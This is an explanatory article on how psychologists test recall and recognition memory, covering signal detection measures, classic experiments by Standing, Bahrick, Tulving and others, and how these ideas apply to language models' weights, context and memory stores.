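# Recall and Recognition in Memory Testing, from Human Experiments to Language Models

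## Recall tests, recognition tests and how each is scored

Psychologists test memory in two main ways. In a recall test, a person tries to produce something they learned earlier without seeing it again. In a recognition test, the person sees an item and must judge whether they have met it before, or pick it out from among wrong answers. People usually do better on recognition, and psychologists have spent about a century trying to explain why. Since 2023, researchers have also given both kinds of test to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to write by predicting the next word in large amounts of text.

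Suppose Ana studies a list of 20 common words, one at a time. Ten minutes later, the experimenter asks her to write down the words on a blank sheet, and she writes down eight of them. The experimenter then shows her 40 words, the 20 from the list mixed with 20 new ones, and she says "old" or "new" to each. She says "old" to 16 of the list words and 4 of the new ones. Ana has scored 40% on the recall test and 80% on the recognition test. A careful experimenter would use a different list for each test, since the first test gives practice for the second.

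Ana's blank sheet is a test of free recall. She gets no help beyond the instruction and can answer in any order, like someone trying to remember a shopping list left at home. In cued recall, the experimenter supplies a hint, or cue, such as "a kind of tree" for *oak*. In serial recall, the items must also be in the right order, as when someone recites a phone number. An essay exam is mostly a recall test, though the question works as a cue, and a fill-in-the-blank exam is cued recall almost by definition.

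The old/new test that Ana took is called yes/no recognition. A police officer who holds up one photograph and asks "Is this the man?" is giving the same kind of test. In forced-choice recognition, the person sees one right item with one or more wrong ones and has to pick the right one, as in a multiple-choice exam. Psychologists call the wrong items foils, and also use that word for the new items in a yes/no test.

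### Why the raw percentages do not compare

Someone who never saw Ana's list would write down almost none of its words, because they would have to guess them from the many thousands of words they know. By guessing, the same person would get about half the answers right on the yes/no test and about a quarter right on a test with four options. A score of 40% is therefore respectable in free recall but below chance in yes/no recognition.

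Recognition scores also depend on the foils, the unseen items mixed in with the studied ones. If the list contains *candle*, the foil *lantern* will fool more people than the foil *Tuesday*, and the experimenter chooses which to use. Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Measuring memory is harder than you think* that nobody can measure memory for seen items alone, because a recognition test measures only the difference between responses to seen and unseen items.

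Recall scores also depend on how willing a person is to write down a doubtful word. Hypnosis sometimes improves recall, but Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that it also increases intrusions, which are wrong items that people report as remembered. Hypnotized people may remember more, or they may just be reporting things they are less sure of. In a recognition test, the experimenter can tell these apart by counting errors on a fixed set of foils, but free recall has no such set.

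### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

A hit is an "old" response to a studied item, and a false alarm is an "old" response to a foil. Ana's hit rate is 16 out of 20, or 0.80, and her false-alarm rate is 4 out of 20, or 0.20.

Scoring a recognition test requires both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes a person who studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says "yes" to every one. The person could have superb memory, or could have total amnesia and say "yes" to everything. A test without new faces can't distinguish the two. Wixted adds that researchers still make this mistake surprisingly often.

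The standard way to combine the two rates comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used in studies of perception, where people had to judge whether a signal was present. The theory assumes that every test item feels familiar to some degree. Studied items feel more familiar than foils on average, but the two groups overlap, because a foil can happen to feel familiar and a studied word that got little attention can feel new. The person picks a cutoff, called the criterion, and says "old" to any item above it. A lax criterion produces more hits than a strict one, but also more false alarms.

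What researchers want is the distance between the two groups, wherever the person put the cutoff. If both groups follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread, that distance is

d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the curve. For Ana, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d-prime is about 1.68. A d-prime of 0 means that the person cannot tell old from new at all.

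Wixted uses two imaginary people to show why d-prime is useful. One calls 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones "old". The other says "old" much more readily, for 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones. Both have a d-prime of about 2, so they differ only in where they set the criterion. Their average accuracy is 84% and 74%, which would make the first person look clearly better.

The formula doesn't work when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. If Ana had recognized all 20 words, the most common remedy, according to Stanislaw and Todorov, would be to enter her hit rate as 19.5/20.

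D-prime also gives a prediction for the other recognition format. In a two-choice test Ana would see one old word and one foil and pick whichever felt more familiar. She goes wrong only when the foil happens to feel stronger. The average gap between the two feelings is still 1.68, but both of them vary, and the difference between two independent quantities with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard deviation of √2. The predicted share of correct choices is therefore

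Φ(d-prime / √2)

where Φ does the reverse of z and turns standard deviations back into a proportion. For Ana that is Φ(1.19), or about 88%. Her memory has not changed, and yet she would score 80% in one recognition format and 88% in the other.

That prediction assumes two equal bell curves, an assumption that often fails. Brady and colleagues illustrate the problem with two invented people, Tim and John, whose data they modeled on real experiments. Each sees 1,000 objects and is then tested on those objects and 1,000 foils. Tim says "old" to 900 of the objects and 500 of the foils, while John says "old" to 800 objects and 150 foils. D-prime is about 1.3 for Tim and 1.9 for John, and the other common measures also favor John. But in this example Tim has the better memory. If he used a criterion as strict as John's, he would have 850 hits and 100 false alarms, which is more hits and fewer false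 alarms than John has. In a two-choice test, Tim would get 87.8% right and John 78.9%, whereas d-prime predicts roughly 82% for Tim and 91% for John.

That result occurs because Tim's familiarity signals in the example do not follow the equal bell curves that d-prime requires. Real data often depart from them in a similar way, with studied items usually varying more in strength than foils. Kroll, Yonelinas and colleagues (2002), in *Separating sensitivity from response bias*, gave people both yes/no and forced-choice tests and concluded that the traditional signal-detection model produced distorted estimates. Brady and colleagues recommend that researchers who only want to know which of two conditions gives better memory use a two-choice test from the start. People do not have to set a criterion for calling an item "old" on such a test, so percent correct ranks the conditions correctly as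 long as people do not favor one position on the page.

### Correcting for guesses

Multiple-choice scores call for a different adjustment. Suppose a student knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, each of which has m options. The share of right answers, p, will be k plus the lucky guesses, (1 − k)/m. Solving for k gives

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

A student who gets 70% on a four-option test has a corrected score of (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 60%. On a 100-question test, this student would know 60 answers, guess on the other 40, and get 10 of those right by luck, for a total of 70. With two options the formula simplifies to 2p − 1, where p is the proportion correct, so Ana's predicted 88% becomes about 77%.

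The correction is useful for comparing a four-option test with a ten-option one, but it assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly. Students often have partial knowledge instead. On a four-option test, a student who can always rule out two options and guesses between the other two will score 50% on average. The corrected score will be about 33%, which implies that the student knows a third of the answers, though they know none outright.

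Brady and colleagues think memory in general is not all-or-none. If it were, hits would rise in a straight line against false alarms as people relaxed their criterion for answering "yes". In most experiments the line is curved, as expected if memories vary in strength. Their objection also applies to percent correct on a yes/no test, which makes sense as a measure of memory only if memory is all-or-none, even though it seems free of theory.

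Recall and recognition scores aren't on the same scale, but researchers can change something about the study phase and see whether both scores change. *Drinking the waters of Lethe* reports an experiment in which people had to remember some words and forget others, and on some trials chose for themselves which to do. They recalled more of the words marked for remembering and also recognized them better, with a d-prime of 1.54 against 0.95 for the words marked for forgetting. Choosing also improved recognition, from 1.12 to 1.37, but had no such effect on recall. Drawing that contrast doesn't require converting a d-prime into a percentage of words recalled, though it is tentative, with 29 people in the recognition analysis.

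### Where a language model can hold information

When a person takes a memory test, the list is out of sight, so the information being tested is in their head. A language model can hold information in three different places, and a test result means something different for each.

The most permanent of these is the model's weights, the numbers inside it that training adjusts, often billions of them. If a model with no internet access correctly names the capital of Peru, the answer came from its weights. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that the facts a model can recite are an unintended side effect of learning to predict text.

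The context is the text a model is given when it answers: the question, the conversation so far and any documents the user has pasted in. Anthropic calls it a kind of working memory. If a user mentions at the start of a chat that her sister lives in Oslo and asks about it ten messages later, the earlier message is still there for the model to use. A test on a list in the context is therefore rather like an open-book exam, though models can still do badly on it. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that models make poorer use of material in the middle of a very long context than of material near its ends.

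Last, information can be kept in an outside store, such as a database of old conversations. A memory system is the software that runs the store and puts selected parts of it into the context. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the system turns a conversation into short facts or summaries, merges duplicates and resolves contradictions (for example, when the sister has moved to Bergen), searches the store when a new question comes in, and over time condenses or deletes old entries. A fact can get lost at any of these steps. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT's early saved memories relied on strong cues, such as a direct request to remember a trip to Singapore, and that anything the system had not written down was lost. In April 2025 the company added a background process that goes through past chats and picks out what to keep, but it warns that ChatGPT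 still does not retain every detail.

*AI Meets Brain* (2025) also divides memory into weights, context and external storage. The borders blur in practice because whatever a memory system finds has to enter the context before the model can use it. Zhang and colleagues suggest practical rules for telling the sources apart. If the model still answers reliably without search, other tools or anything carried over from earlier sessions, the information is in the weights. If it can answer only when the information is in the prompt, and does better or worse depending on where in the prompt it sits, the source is the context. If the answer depends on search results and the model can cite the passage, the source is external storage.

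Developers can also train a model further to store a user's history in its weights. *Route to Remember* (2026) found that this worked well for recent facts, but that the model forgot them as they aged and could not detect when a fact had never been recorded. Answering confidently about something nobody ever said resembles a false alarm. The paper's remedy was to have the model answer from its weights and then check the answer against a text store.

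### Two meanings of "recall"

People who build search engines use "recall" differently, to mean the share of all relevant items that a search finds. Suppose a user asks a chatbot which restaurants she liked on her travels, and the answer is spread over four stored passages. If the memory system's search returns ten passages, including three of those four, its recall is 75%. Evidence recall is a clearer name for this measure. A single paper can use both meanings. Zhang and colleagues use "closed-book recall" for facts that a model produces from its weights, and "Recall@k" for the share of all relevant passages that appear in the top k search results.

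Despite its name, evidence recall is closer to a recognition score. Stanislaw and Todorov list information retrieval among the tasks that signal detection theory covers, with relevant items corresponding to old words and irrelevant ones to foils. On that reading, evidence recall is a hit rate, so a search that returns the entire store will score 100%, just like the person who says "yes" to every face. Capping the number of results at k prevents this. A high score still doesn't show what the model does with the results, and Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring separately whether the search found the right passage, whether the answer is faithful to it, and how well the model uses it once it is in the context.

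## Why people usually recognize more than they recall

Recognition scores can be roughly compared with recall scores after correcting for guessing. Standing (1973) made this comparison in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*. He presented 200 items, for five seconds each, to each of several groups of ten students, using a different kind of material for each group. The students had 40 minutes to write down everything they could remember. Then they picked the old item from each of 40 pairs that contained one old item and one new one.

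| Material (200 items) | Items recalled | Items recognized, corrected for guessing | Recognized ÷ recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 51.6 | 175 | 3.4 |
| Words, heard | 37.5 | 142.5 | 3.8 |
| Words, seen | 24.5 | 134.5 | 5.5 |
| Nonsense syllables | 11.3 | 48.5 | 4.3 |

The students who saw words chose correctly in about 84% of the pairs. Correcting for guessing lowers this to 67%, or 134.5 words out of 200. They had written down fewer than 25 on the recall test. Taking that test first may have given them useful practice on the words they recalled, but it can't account for the other 110.

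Standing cites C. W. Luh's 1922 work for the observation that people recognize more than they recall, by a factor that depends on the material and on the number of options in the recognition test. Standing tested whether people remember pictures well only because pictures suit recognition tests, and found that pictures also came out ahead in recall. Their ratio of recognition to recall was the lowest of the four. To measure recall of pictures, students wrote short descriptions, such as "Train crossing a trestle", and judges decided whether each one fitted a picture in the set. Standing also had the descriptions compared with 200 pictures the students had never seen, and one in eight matched one of them by accident. The recall score allows for this.

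### Thousands of pictures and fifty years of classmates

Recognition scores can be very high. In Roger Shepard's 1967 experiment, which researchers have since repeated with language models, people looked at 612 pictures for about six seconds each and took a two-choice test immediately afterwards. According to Standing, they picked the right picture 98% of the time. Similar tests gave 90% for single words and 88% for short sentences. After correcting for guessing, the scores are 96%, 80% and 76%.

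In the 1970 paper *Perception and memory for pictures*, Standing, Conezio and Haber showed people as many as 2,560 photographs for ten seconds each. People still got more than 90% right on a recognition test up to three days later. Showing each picture for just one second lowered accuracy only slightly.

Standing then tested memory for 10,000 pictures. Five students watched 2,000 slides a day for five days, at five seconds a slide, and took a test of 160 pairs at the end of the last day. They got about 83% right, which corresponds to remembering 6,600 pictures after correcting for guessing. Other groups saw shorter lists and took the test two days later. Of 1,000 items, they retained an estimated 615 when the items were words, 770 when they were ordinary snapshots, and 880 when they were pictures that judges had selected as striking, such as a dog holding a pipe in its mouth.

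Standing found no upper limit on the number of pictures people could retain. For ordinary snapshots, the number retained grew roughly in proportion to S^0.93, where S is the number shown, so doubling the list multiplied the number retained by about 1.9. The percentage retained fell slowly as the list got longer. Standing calculated that someone who saw a million striking pictures would retain 731,400 of them, though that extrapolation goes far beyond the data.

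Recognition also lasts a long time. In *Fifty years of memory for names and faces*, Bahrick, Bahrick and Wittlinger (1975) tested 392 high school graduates, who had left school between two weeks and 57 years earlier, on classmates from their yearbooks. *Bahrick et al (1975)*, a summary on the teaching site InThinking, describes the tests. In free recall, the graduates had eight minutes to list as many classmates as they could. In a recognition test, they tried to pick out the one classmate among five photographs. They also matched names with faces, and in a cued-recall test they tried to name a classmate from a portrait.

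The graduates identified and matched names and faces with about 90% accuracy for at least 15 years after leaving school, but their free recall of names fell by about 60% over 48 years. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope (1991), in *On the Very Long-Term Retention of Knowledge Acquired Through Formal Education*, add that the ability to name people from their portraits also declined steadily, while face recognition declined markedly only after about 35 years. So the graduates often recognized a person in a portrait but could not recall the name.

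Bahrick and colleagues compared different people at different ages rather than following one group through life. They adjusted statistically for differences in how well people had originally learned the names. But Conway and colleagues point out that the people tested after about 47 years were in their late sixties, so the sharp drop at the end may reflect aging as much as the passage of time.

Most people have recognized a face without being able to recall the name. This doesn't show that they are worse at names than at faces, as many conclude, because naming someone tests recall and knowing the face tests recognition. *I recognise your name but I can't remember your face* explains this problem and reports that when participants were tested by recognition on both, using people they had not known before, they recognized names better than faces. *An ecological study of professors' memory for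 student names and faces* similarly found that six months after a course ended, professors' recall of students' names had fallen sharply, but their recognition of the names remained perfect.

### How much depends on the foils

Standing chose the foils at random from the same collection of very varied snapshots, so a person who remembered only that a picture had an ox in it would have passed almost any trial with that picture. The estimate of 6,600 is for pictures that people could tell from a randomly chosen one. They might have failed on many of these if the foil had shown the same subject, such as another ox.

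Adding more foils lowers the raw score, but when the foils are random, this is mostly because there are fewer lucky guesses. In another of Standing's experiments, four people studied lists of 100 items and then looked for one old item among 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 options. With words, they chose correctly about 84% of the time from two options and 59% from 32. With pictures, the score fell only from 98% to 92%. After the guessing correction, scores showed little or no steady decline as options were added, and averaged about 66 words and 90 pictures out of 100.

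People more often mistake foils, the unstudied words on a recognition test, for studied words when the two are similar. Bower, Clark and colleagues (1969), in *Hierarchical Retrieval Schemes in Recall of Categorized Word Lists*, had people study 112 words from categories such as minerals, then tick the words they recognized on a sheet that also contained 112 foils. Half of the foils were unrelated nouns, and the other half could have belonged to the studied categories. After one look at a scrambled list, people ticked 2–3% of the unrelated foils and 6–10% of the related ones. Those who studied the list again and took a second test with the same foils ticked 7% of the unrelated foils and 19% of the related ones, probably because the foils had become familiar.

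Recognition was still better than recall even with the related foils. People ticked about 60% of the studied words after one look at a scrambled list, while others who had to write the words down recalled about 25%. Much closer foils can make recognition very hard. Standing describes only one clear case of poor picture memory in the earlier literature, an experiment in which Goldstein and Chance (1970) deliberately used extremely confusable items.

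One reason is that a partial memory helps more in some tests than in others. Suppose someone remembers only that a list included a stringed instrument. If the options are *violin* and *Tuesday*, they can pick the right one. If the options are *violin*, *viola*, *cello* and *harp*, they have to guess, and they would probably do no better than in a recall test, where *violin* is the obvious word to write. The two tests are almost the same when someone has to remember a single digit, because there are ten possible answers whether or not the digits are listed. Most recall tests leave far more answers open than that, so part of the usual advantage of recognition comes from how many answers the experimenter has ruled out in advance.

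Background knowledge can also help a person rule out foils. Conway and colleagues describe an objection by the psychologist Ulric Neisser to studies that found very long-lasting memory for school subjects. Neisser argued that former students who remember only a general outline of a subject may guess which options look right, and so score above chance on details they have forgotten. When Conway and colleagues tested former psychology students on researchers' names, they took foils from telephone directories and matched them to the real names in length and first letter. A control group that had never taken the course did no better than chance, so general knowledge alone did not help people pick the real names.

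### The strength account

Early explanations of the gap relied on a single quantity, the strength of the record, or trace, that studying an item leaves in memory. On this strength account, recall and recognition depend on the same trace, but recall needs a stronger one. Suppose strengths range from 0 to 100, and Ana needs 70 to recall a word but only 30 to recognize it. She could both recall and recognize *oak* at 85, only recognize *candle* at 50, and neither recall nor recognize *ribbon* at 10.

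This simple account explains a good deal. Traces that weaken over the years will drop below the recall threshold long before they drop below the recognition threshold, which is roughly what happened to the graduates' memory for their classmates. The study of professors took the perfect recognition of names as evidence that the stored names had not weakened at all, but on the strength account, a name could weaken a great deal and still be recognized.

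People recall common words better than rare ones, but in a recognition test they have a higher hit rate for the rare words (Mandler, Goodman and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1982, *The word-frequency paradox in recognition*). Criss, Aue and Smith (2011) add that rare words also draw fewer false alarms, so a greater willingness to say "old" to unusual words cannot explain the difference. Nor can the strength of a single memory trace, because a stronger trace should improve both recall and recognition. A review by Popov and Reder describes the effects of frequency as dependent on the conditions of study and testing, but that variation is no easier to explain with a single strength.

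Organizing a list also affects the two tests differently. Bower and colleagues projected their 112 words as four trees. The words were either organized, with *minerals* at the top, subcategories such as *metals* and *stones* below it and examples at the bottom, or scrambled over the same tree shapes. Some students then wrote down the words they remembered, while others took the recognition test. The students then saw the words again and took another test. The table gives the averages. Its last column comes from a simple formula that Bower and colleagues tried out, which assumes that a person recognizes every word they could have recalled and half of the words they could not.

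| Words seen | Recalled | Recognized (hits) | Hits the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled, one look | 25% | 61% | 63% |
| Organized, one look | 63% | 84% | 82% |
| Scrambled, two looks | 41% | 79% | 71% |
| Organized, two looks | 89% | 92% | 94% |

Organization raised recall by 38 points after one look and 48 after two, and raised recognition by 23 and 13 points. Bower and colleagues were cautious about treating this as strong evidence that organization mainly helps people find words rather than store them, because the two scores are not on the same scale. Their formula for predicting recognition from recall halves any difference in recall, so a smaller gain in recognition is not surprising by itself. The formula predicts hit rates reasonably well, although its predicted gain after two looks is 24 points, almost twice the actual 13. It also does not predict false alarms.

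The recognition gain might also have arisen because students with scrambled trees looked at fewer words. Each tree stayed on the screen as a whole, so these students may have spent time trying to make sense of it. Bower and colleagues planned to check this by showing the words one at a time.

Other experiments show the difference between recall and recognition more clearly. In *Semantic processing and organization in free recall*, people worked some words into the sentences of an ongoing story they made up, while other words were labeled only "remember". They recalled the story words better, both after a minute and after a day, but recognized the two kinds of word equally well. It is less certain that organization was the cause, since people recalled the story words in no more organized an order than the other words. Latonas (1980), in a thesis, cites an earlier finding that almost any instructions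 prepare people adequately for a recognition test, but only specific instructions get them to organize the material well enough for recall.

John Anderson and Gordon Bower had a more basic objection to explaining recognition by strength. People have seen the word *dog* thousands of times, so in a recognition test they have to judge whether it was on a particular list. A word they read three times yesterday could easily have a stronger trace than a word they read once today, so they couldn't use strength alone to identify the word from today's list. In Anderson and Bower's view, people have to retrieve something about the occasion when they saw the word.

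### Generating candidates and checking them

Latonas traces the main alternative explanation to G. E. Müller in 1913 and Walter Kintsch in 1970. It treats recall as a search followed by a check, and recognition as the check alone. Bower and colleagues describe how this would work for one of their trees. A person who has recalled the heading for masonry stones uses it as a cue, and granite, limestone, sandstone and flagstone come to mind. The person checks each word for a sign that it appeared on the recent list. *Granite* and *limestone* pass, so the person writes them down and leaves out the other two. In a recognition test, the experimenter provides the word, so the person only has to check it.

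Anderson and Bower (1974), in *A propositional theory of recognition memory*, describe what the check might consist of. When people study *dog*, they store a marker for that occasion, linked to whatever they noticed at the time, such as the list they were on, the color of the print, the thought of a dog chasing a cat, or a rumbling stomach. At the test, the word leads back to the marker, which leads to these details. Sometimes the details show directly that the word was on the list, and sometimes the person has to infer it. Someone who remembers seeing *cat* in red, and knows that every word on the list was red, can conclude that *cat* was on it. The more evidence a person finds, the more confident they will be, which explains why recognition comes in degrees without assuming that people simply judge by the strength of a memory.

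The arithmetic of the account is simple:

P(recall) = P(generate) × P(recognize)

Ana recognized 80% of her 20 words and recalled eight. If half of the 20 came to mind during the recall test and she recognized 80% of those, she would write down 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the list, or eight words. This calculation assumes that the ten words that came to mind were no easier to recognize than the other ten. If they were easier, P(recognize) has to be the chance of recognizing a word that has already come to mind, and Ana would have needed to generate fewer than ten words to recall eight.

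The word-frequency reversal, in which people recall common words better but recognize rare words better, can occur if recall requires both bringing a word to mind and checking it. Suppose, hypothetically, that common words have a 0.6 chance of coming to mind and a 0.7 chance of passing the check, while rare words have chances of 0.4 and 0.85. People would recall 42% of the common words and 34% of the rare ones, but still do better on the rare words in a recognition test. This two-part account allows the two tests to disagree, which the strength account does not, but it doesn't explain why rare words would be easier to check.

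Organization fits this account too, because a tree of categories gives people a route to follow when they search memory. In an experiment by Bower and colleagues, students who had seen the organized trees once recalled a word at the lowest level 66% of the time if they had recalled the category directly above it, and 30% of the time if they had not. For students who had seen the words scrambled, the difference was much smaller (23% against 17%). The students' errors also looked like candidates that had wrongly passed the recognition check. In the first two rounds, students with organized trees produced 20 words that had not been on the list, and all 20 were plausible members of a category that had been.

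Another experiment in the same paper tested the search more directly. Students learned 48 words in groups of four, such as four metals, and recalled about 35 of them. Some then learned a second list, made up of the category names for the first. When they tried to recall everything, they remembered 42.2 of the original words, up from 35.6, without having seen them again. Students who learned irrelevant categories or read Peanuts cartoons did not improve until the experimenter gave them the relevant category names, and then they gained about as much. Almost all of the improvement came from groups that students had missed entirely. In the groups they did remember, the number of words they recalled per group hardly changed, staying between three and four. So the students had stored words that they could recall only when given the category names.

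McDaniel and Bugg (2008) still considered this approach viable, with modifications. In their version, the connections between items guide the search, while information about each item lets people tell studied items from others that come to mind. That division would explain why a study method that improves one kind of information can help recall or recognition but do little for the other.

The account also predicts that people should never recall more of a list than they can recognize, provided that they apply the same standard in both tests, because P(generate) cannot be greater than 1. The prediction also applies to single words. A word that someone recalls has already passed the check, so they should recognize it when they see it. Occasional exceptions would not be a serious problem, because a person may be more cautious on one test than on the other. The strength account makes the same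 prediction, because any trace above the recall threshold is also above the recognition threshold. Both accounts therefore had trouble explaining later experiments in which people recalled words that they failed to recognize. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving (1968) found this for about 10% of the words in a list of pairs that people had learned perfectly.

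## Words that people recall but fail to recognize

In 1973 Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson published an experiment in which people did far better on cued recall than on recognition of the same words. *Encoding specificity revisited* (2012) describes its four phases.

People first studied pairs of weakly associated words, such as *whisky–WATER*. They had to learn the word in capitals, the target, and were told that the other word might help them remember it. They then saw a new cue that was strongly associated with the target, such as *lake*, and wrote down six words that it brought to mind, perhaps *water*, *swim*, *cup*, *blue*, *fish* and *boat*. Next they circled any words on their own lists that they remembered studying in capitals. Finally they saw the original cues again, such as *whisky*, and tried to recall the target that had gone with each.

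On the recognition test in Tulving and Thomson's first experiment, people circled only 24% of the targets they had written down, but they later recalled 63% of the targets from the original cues. Forgetting can't explain the difference, because the recognition test came first. Nobody circled *water*, though at least 13 people had written it down.

This result is hard to reconcile with the generate-and-recognize account, which treats recall as a search for candidates followed by a check. Tulving and Thomson had people carry out both steps on paper, and the same people then recalled far more of the targets than they had recognized during the check.

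The result doesn't mean that recall is generally easier than recognition, because the original cues helped people a great deal on the recall test. Tulving had already said that without the cues in the 1968 experiment, people would have recalled fewer words than they recognized. In the 1973 recognition test, each target also appeared among words that *lake* or another new cue had suggested, and those words may have misled people. Tulving later compared the two tests using the same cues in both.

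### Cues that match what people stored

Tulving and Thomson explained the result with a principle they called encoding specificity, which holds that a cue helps people remember an event only to the extent that it matches what they stored about the event at the time. Someone who studies *whisky–WATER* stores *water* as something to drink. *Lake* brings to mind water as something to swim in, so the word doesn't remind them of what they studied, even though the spelling is the same.

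In *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, Thomson and Tulving (1970) had earlier tested encoding specificity against a rival they called the associative continuity hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, *white* is a good cue for *black* because people strongly associate the two words, whatever they had in mind when they studied *black*. Encoding specificity implies that *white* will not help someone who studied *black* in the pair *train–BLACK*.

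In the first experiment, students studied 24 words, either alone, with a weak cue such as *train*, or with a strong cue such as *white*. Other people, asked to say the first word that came to mind for each cue, had given the studied word 42% of the time for strong cues and 1% of the time for weak cues. The students then tried to recall the words with no cues, weak cues or strong cues. Each condition had 15 students, and the table gives the average number of words they recalled.

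| Studied with | No cue at test | Weak cue at test | Strong cue at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 14.1 | 11.1 | 19.0 |
| Weak cue | 10.7 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Strong cue | 12.2 | 9.2 | 20.2 |

Weak cues helped only the students who had studied them. If encoding specificity is strictly true, strong cues should not have helped students who had studied weak ones, and these students should have recalled about 10.7 words. They should have recalled about 19 if associative continuity is strictly true. They recalled 13.9, which supports neither hypothesis in its strict form.

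Thomson and Tulving suspected that some students had ignored the weak cues and studied the targets alone. In a second experiment, they first gave students two lists with the same weak cues at study and at test, so that the students would learn to rely on them. Students recalled 18.3 of 24 words on these lists. When strong cues unexpectedly replaced the weak ones at the next test, recall fell to about 5.5 words, no better than the 7.1 that students recalled when they unexpectedly got no cues. Students who had studied the words alone still benefited from strong cues, recalling more than 16 words with them, compared with 11 on earlier lists without cues.

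The sudden switch might have confused the students, or the first lists might have taught them to answer every cue with a weak associate. A third experiment therefore mixed weak and strong pairs in every list, and the final test showed the cues in columns headed "old" and "new". Students recalled 73% of the words when given the weak cue they had studied, and 33% when given a new strong cue. Thomson and Tulving judged that people would recall about 33% with no cue, but they based this on their other experiments because this one had no uncued condition.

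Switching from a strong cue at study to a weak one at test reduced recall to 3%. Encoding specificity does not explain why this mismatch does so much more harm than switching from a weak cue to a strong one. Thomson and Tulving conceded that the difference fit associative continuity somewhat better, and claimed only that encoding specificity fit the evidence better overall.

### Whether the principle can fail a test

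Researchers can't directly observe what a person has stored in memory. So when a cue works, a defender of encoding specificity can say that the person must have stored something that matches it, and when it doesn't work, that they must not have. Used this way, the principle fits any result. Tulving's 1983 version says that someone will recollect an event if and only if the stored trace and the information at retrieval are "sufficiently similar", which can fit many different results unless there is a separate way to measure similarity.

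Thomson and Tulving came close to this problem when they blamed the awkward result of their first experiment on students not storing the words as intended. But they then tested that explanation by predicting that strong cues would stop helping once students had learned to rely on weak ones, and this prediction could have been wrong.

A stricter test measures the match separately from memory. *Encoding specificity revisited* reports three such experiments, prompted by an odd result in the 1973 data. People had recognized some targets, including *queen* and *stupid*, more than half the time but had never recognized others, including *water* and *cold*. The two cues may have brought out the same sense of the word for some targets but not for others. For example, people studied *weak* with *brave* and generated it from *strong*, and both cues suggest much the same kind of weakness. They studied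 *cold* with *ground* and generated it from *hot*, and these cues may suggest different kinds of cold.

In the first of the new experiments, 60 students studied targets with a cue that was similar in meaning (*milkmaid–WOMAN*), contrasting (*groom–WOMAN*) or unrelated (*floor–WOMAN*). They later generated the targets from a similar cue, such as *female*, or a contrasting one, such as *man*. Separate groups of judges rated how the words in each pair were related and how close the target's senses were in the study and test pairs. The senses were rated closest when both cues were similar to the target, and next closest when both contrasted with it. The table shows how many of their generated targets the students then recognized.

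| Cue at study | Generated from a similar cue | Generated from a contrasting cue |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 46% | 46% |
| Contrasting | 32% | 53% |
| Unrelated | 27% | 36% |

Students recognized 46% and 53% of targets when the two cues were of the same type. Recognition was predicted to be lower when one cue was similar and the other contrasting. It was lower (32%) when students studied a target with a contrasting cue and generated it from a similar one, but not in the reverse combination (46%). The paper concludes that recognition also depends on how much meaning the study cue adds to the target, whether or not the two cues match.

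The recall test raised a similar difficulty, because students recalled some types of pair much better than others even though they were all given exactly the cues they had studied. A match between cue and memory evidently matters, but it isn't enough to predict how much people will remember.

### The Tulving-Wiseman relation

In 1975, Tulving and Wiseman compared results from 40 conditions in 12 experiments. For each condition, they looked at the share of all the words that people recognized and the share of the recalled words that they recognized. The results lay close to a single curve, which Muter (1984), in *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning*, gives in this form:

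P(recognized given recalled) = P(recognized) + c[P(recognized) − P(recognized)²]

with c equal to 0.5. Suppose people recognize 60% of the words on a list. The curve predicts that they will recognize 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.36) = 0.72 of the words they recall, so 28% of the words they can recall will go unrecognized.

If recall and recognition were independent, c would be 0, and people would recognize 60% of the recalled words, the same as for the whole list. The predicted 72% is much closer to that than to the 100% expected if recalling a word always required recognizing it. The increase over the whole-list rate is largest when people recognize half of all the words, and even then it is only 12.5 percentage points. On this evidence, recalling a word from its cue is a poor predictor of recognizing it.

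### Words with more than one sense

In 1974, Reder, Anderson and Bjork defended the generate-and-recognize account by revising it to assume that memory contains a separate entry for each sense of a word. *Whisky* leads to the entry for water as a drink, which carries a marker from the study list, while *lake* leads to another entry for water, which has no marker. *Recallable but not recognizable* (Ozubko, Sirianni and colleagues, 2021) gives a clearer example. Someone who studies *general* next to *military* may imagine an army officer, and then fail to recognize *general* next to *specific*, where it is in effect a different word with the same spelling.

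If this is right, people should always recognize a word they can recall if it has only one sense. Reder and colleagues assumed that rare words have fewer senses than common ones, and found that people recalled more common words than they recognized, but recognized more rare words than they recalled. Tulving and Wiseman reanalyzed the data and found that both kinds of word fit their curve. The two findings are compatible because Reder and colleagues compared total scores on the two tests, while the curve concerns how many of the recalled words people also recognized.

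Tulving and Watkins objected in 1977 that a rare word can have several senses too. They tested words with only one meaning in the dictionary, such as *cactus* and *handshake*, and found the usual amount of recognition failure. Muter replied that a word with one dictionary meaning may still have several entries in memory, since there are many species of cactus and more than one kind of handshake. A name like Kierkegaard is more likely to have a single entry, because most people know of at most one person with that name.

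Muter gave 24 students a sheet of 96 surnames, half of which belonged to famous people, and asked them to circle the famous ones. The students then tried to complete the famous names from descriptions, such as "Author of *The Last of the Mohicans*: James Fenimore". Half of the famous names were common ones, like Cooper, and half were unusual ones that did not appear in the Toronto telephone directory.

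The students recognized about 46% of the common names and 47% of the unusual ones. From these rates, the Tulving-Wiseman curve predicts that they would have failed to recognize about 42% of the common names they recalled and 40% of the unusual ones. The actual figures were 35% for common names and 1.4% for unusual ones. The 1.4% represents two cases, one student who recalled Ataturk without having recognized the name and another who did the same with Curie.

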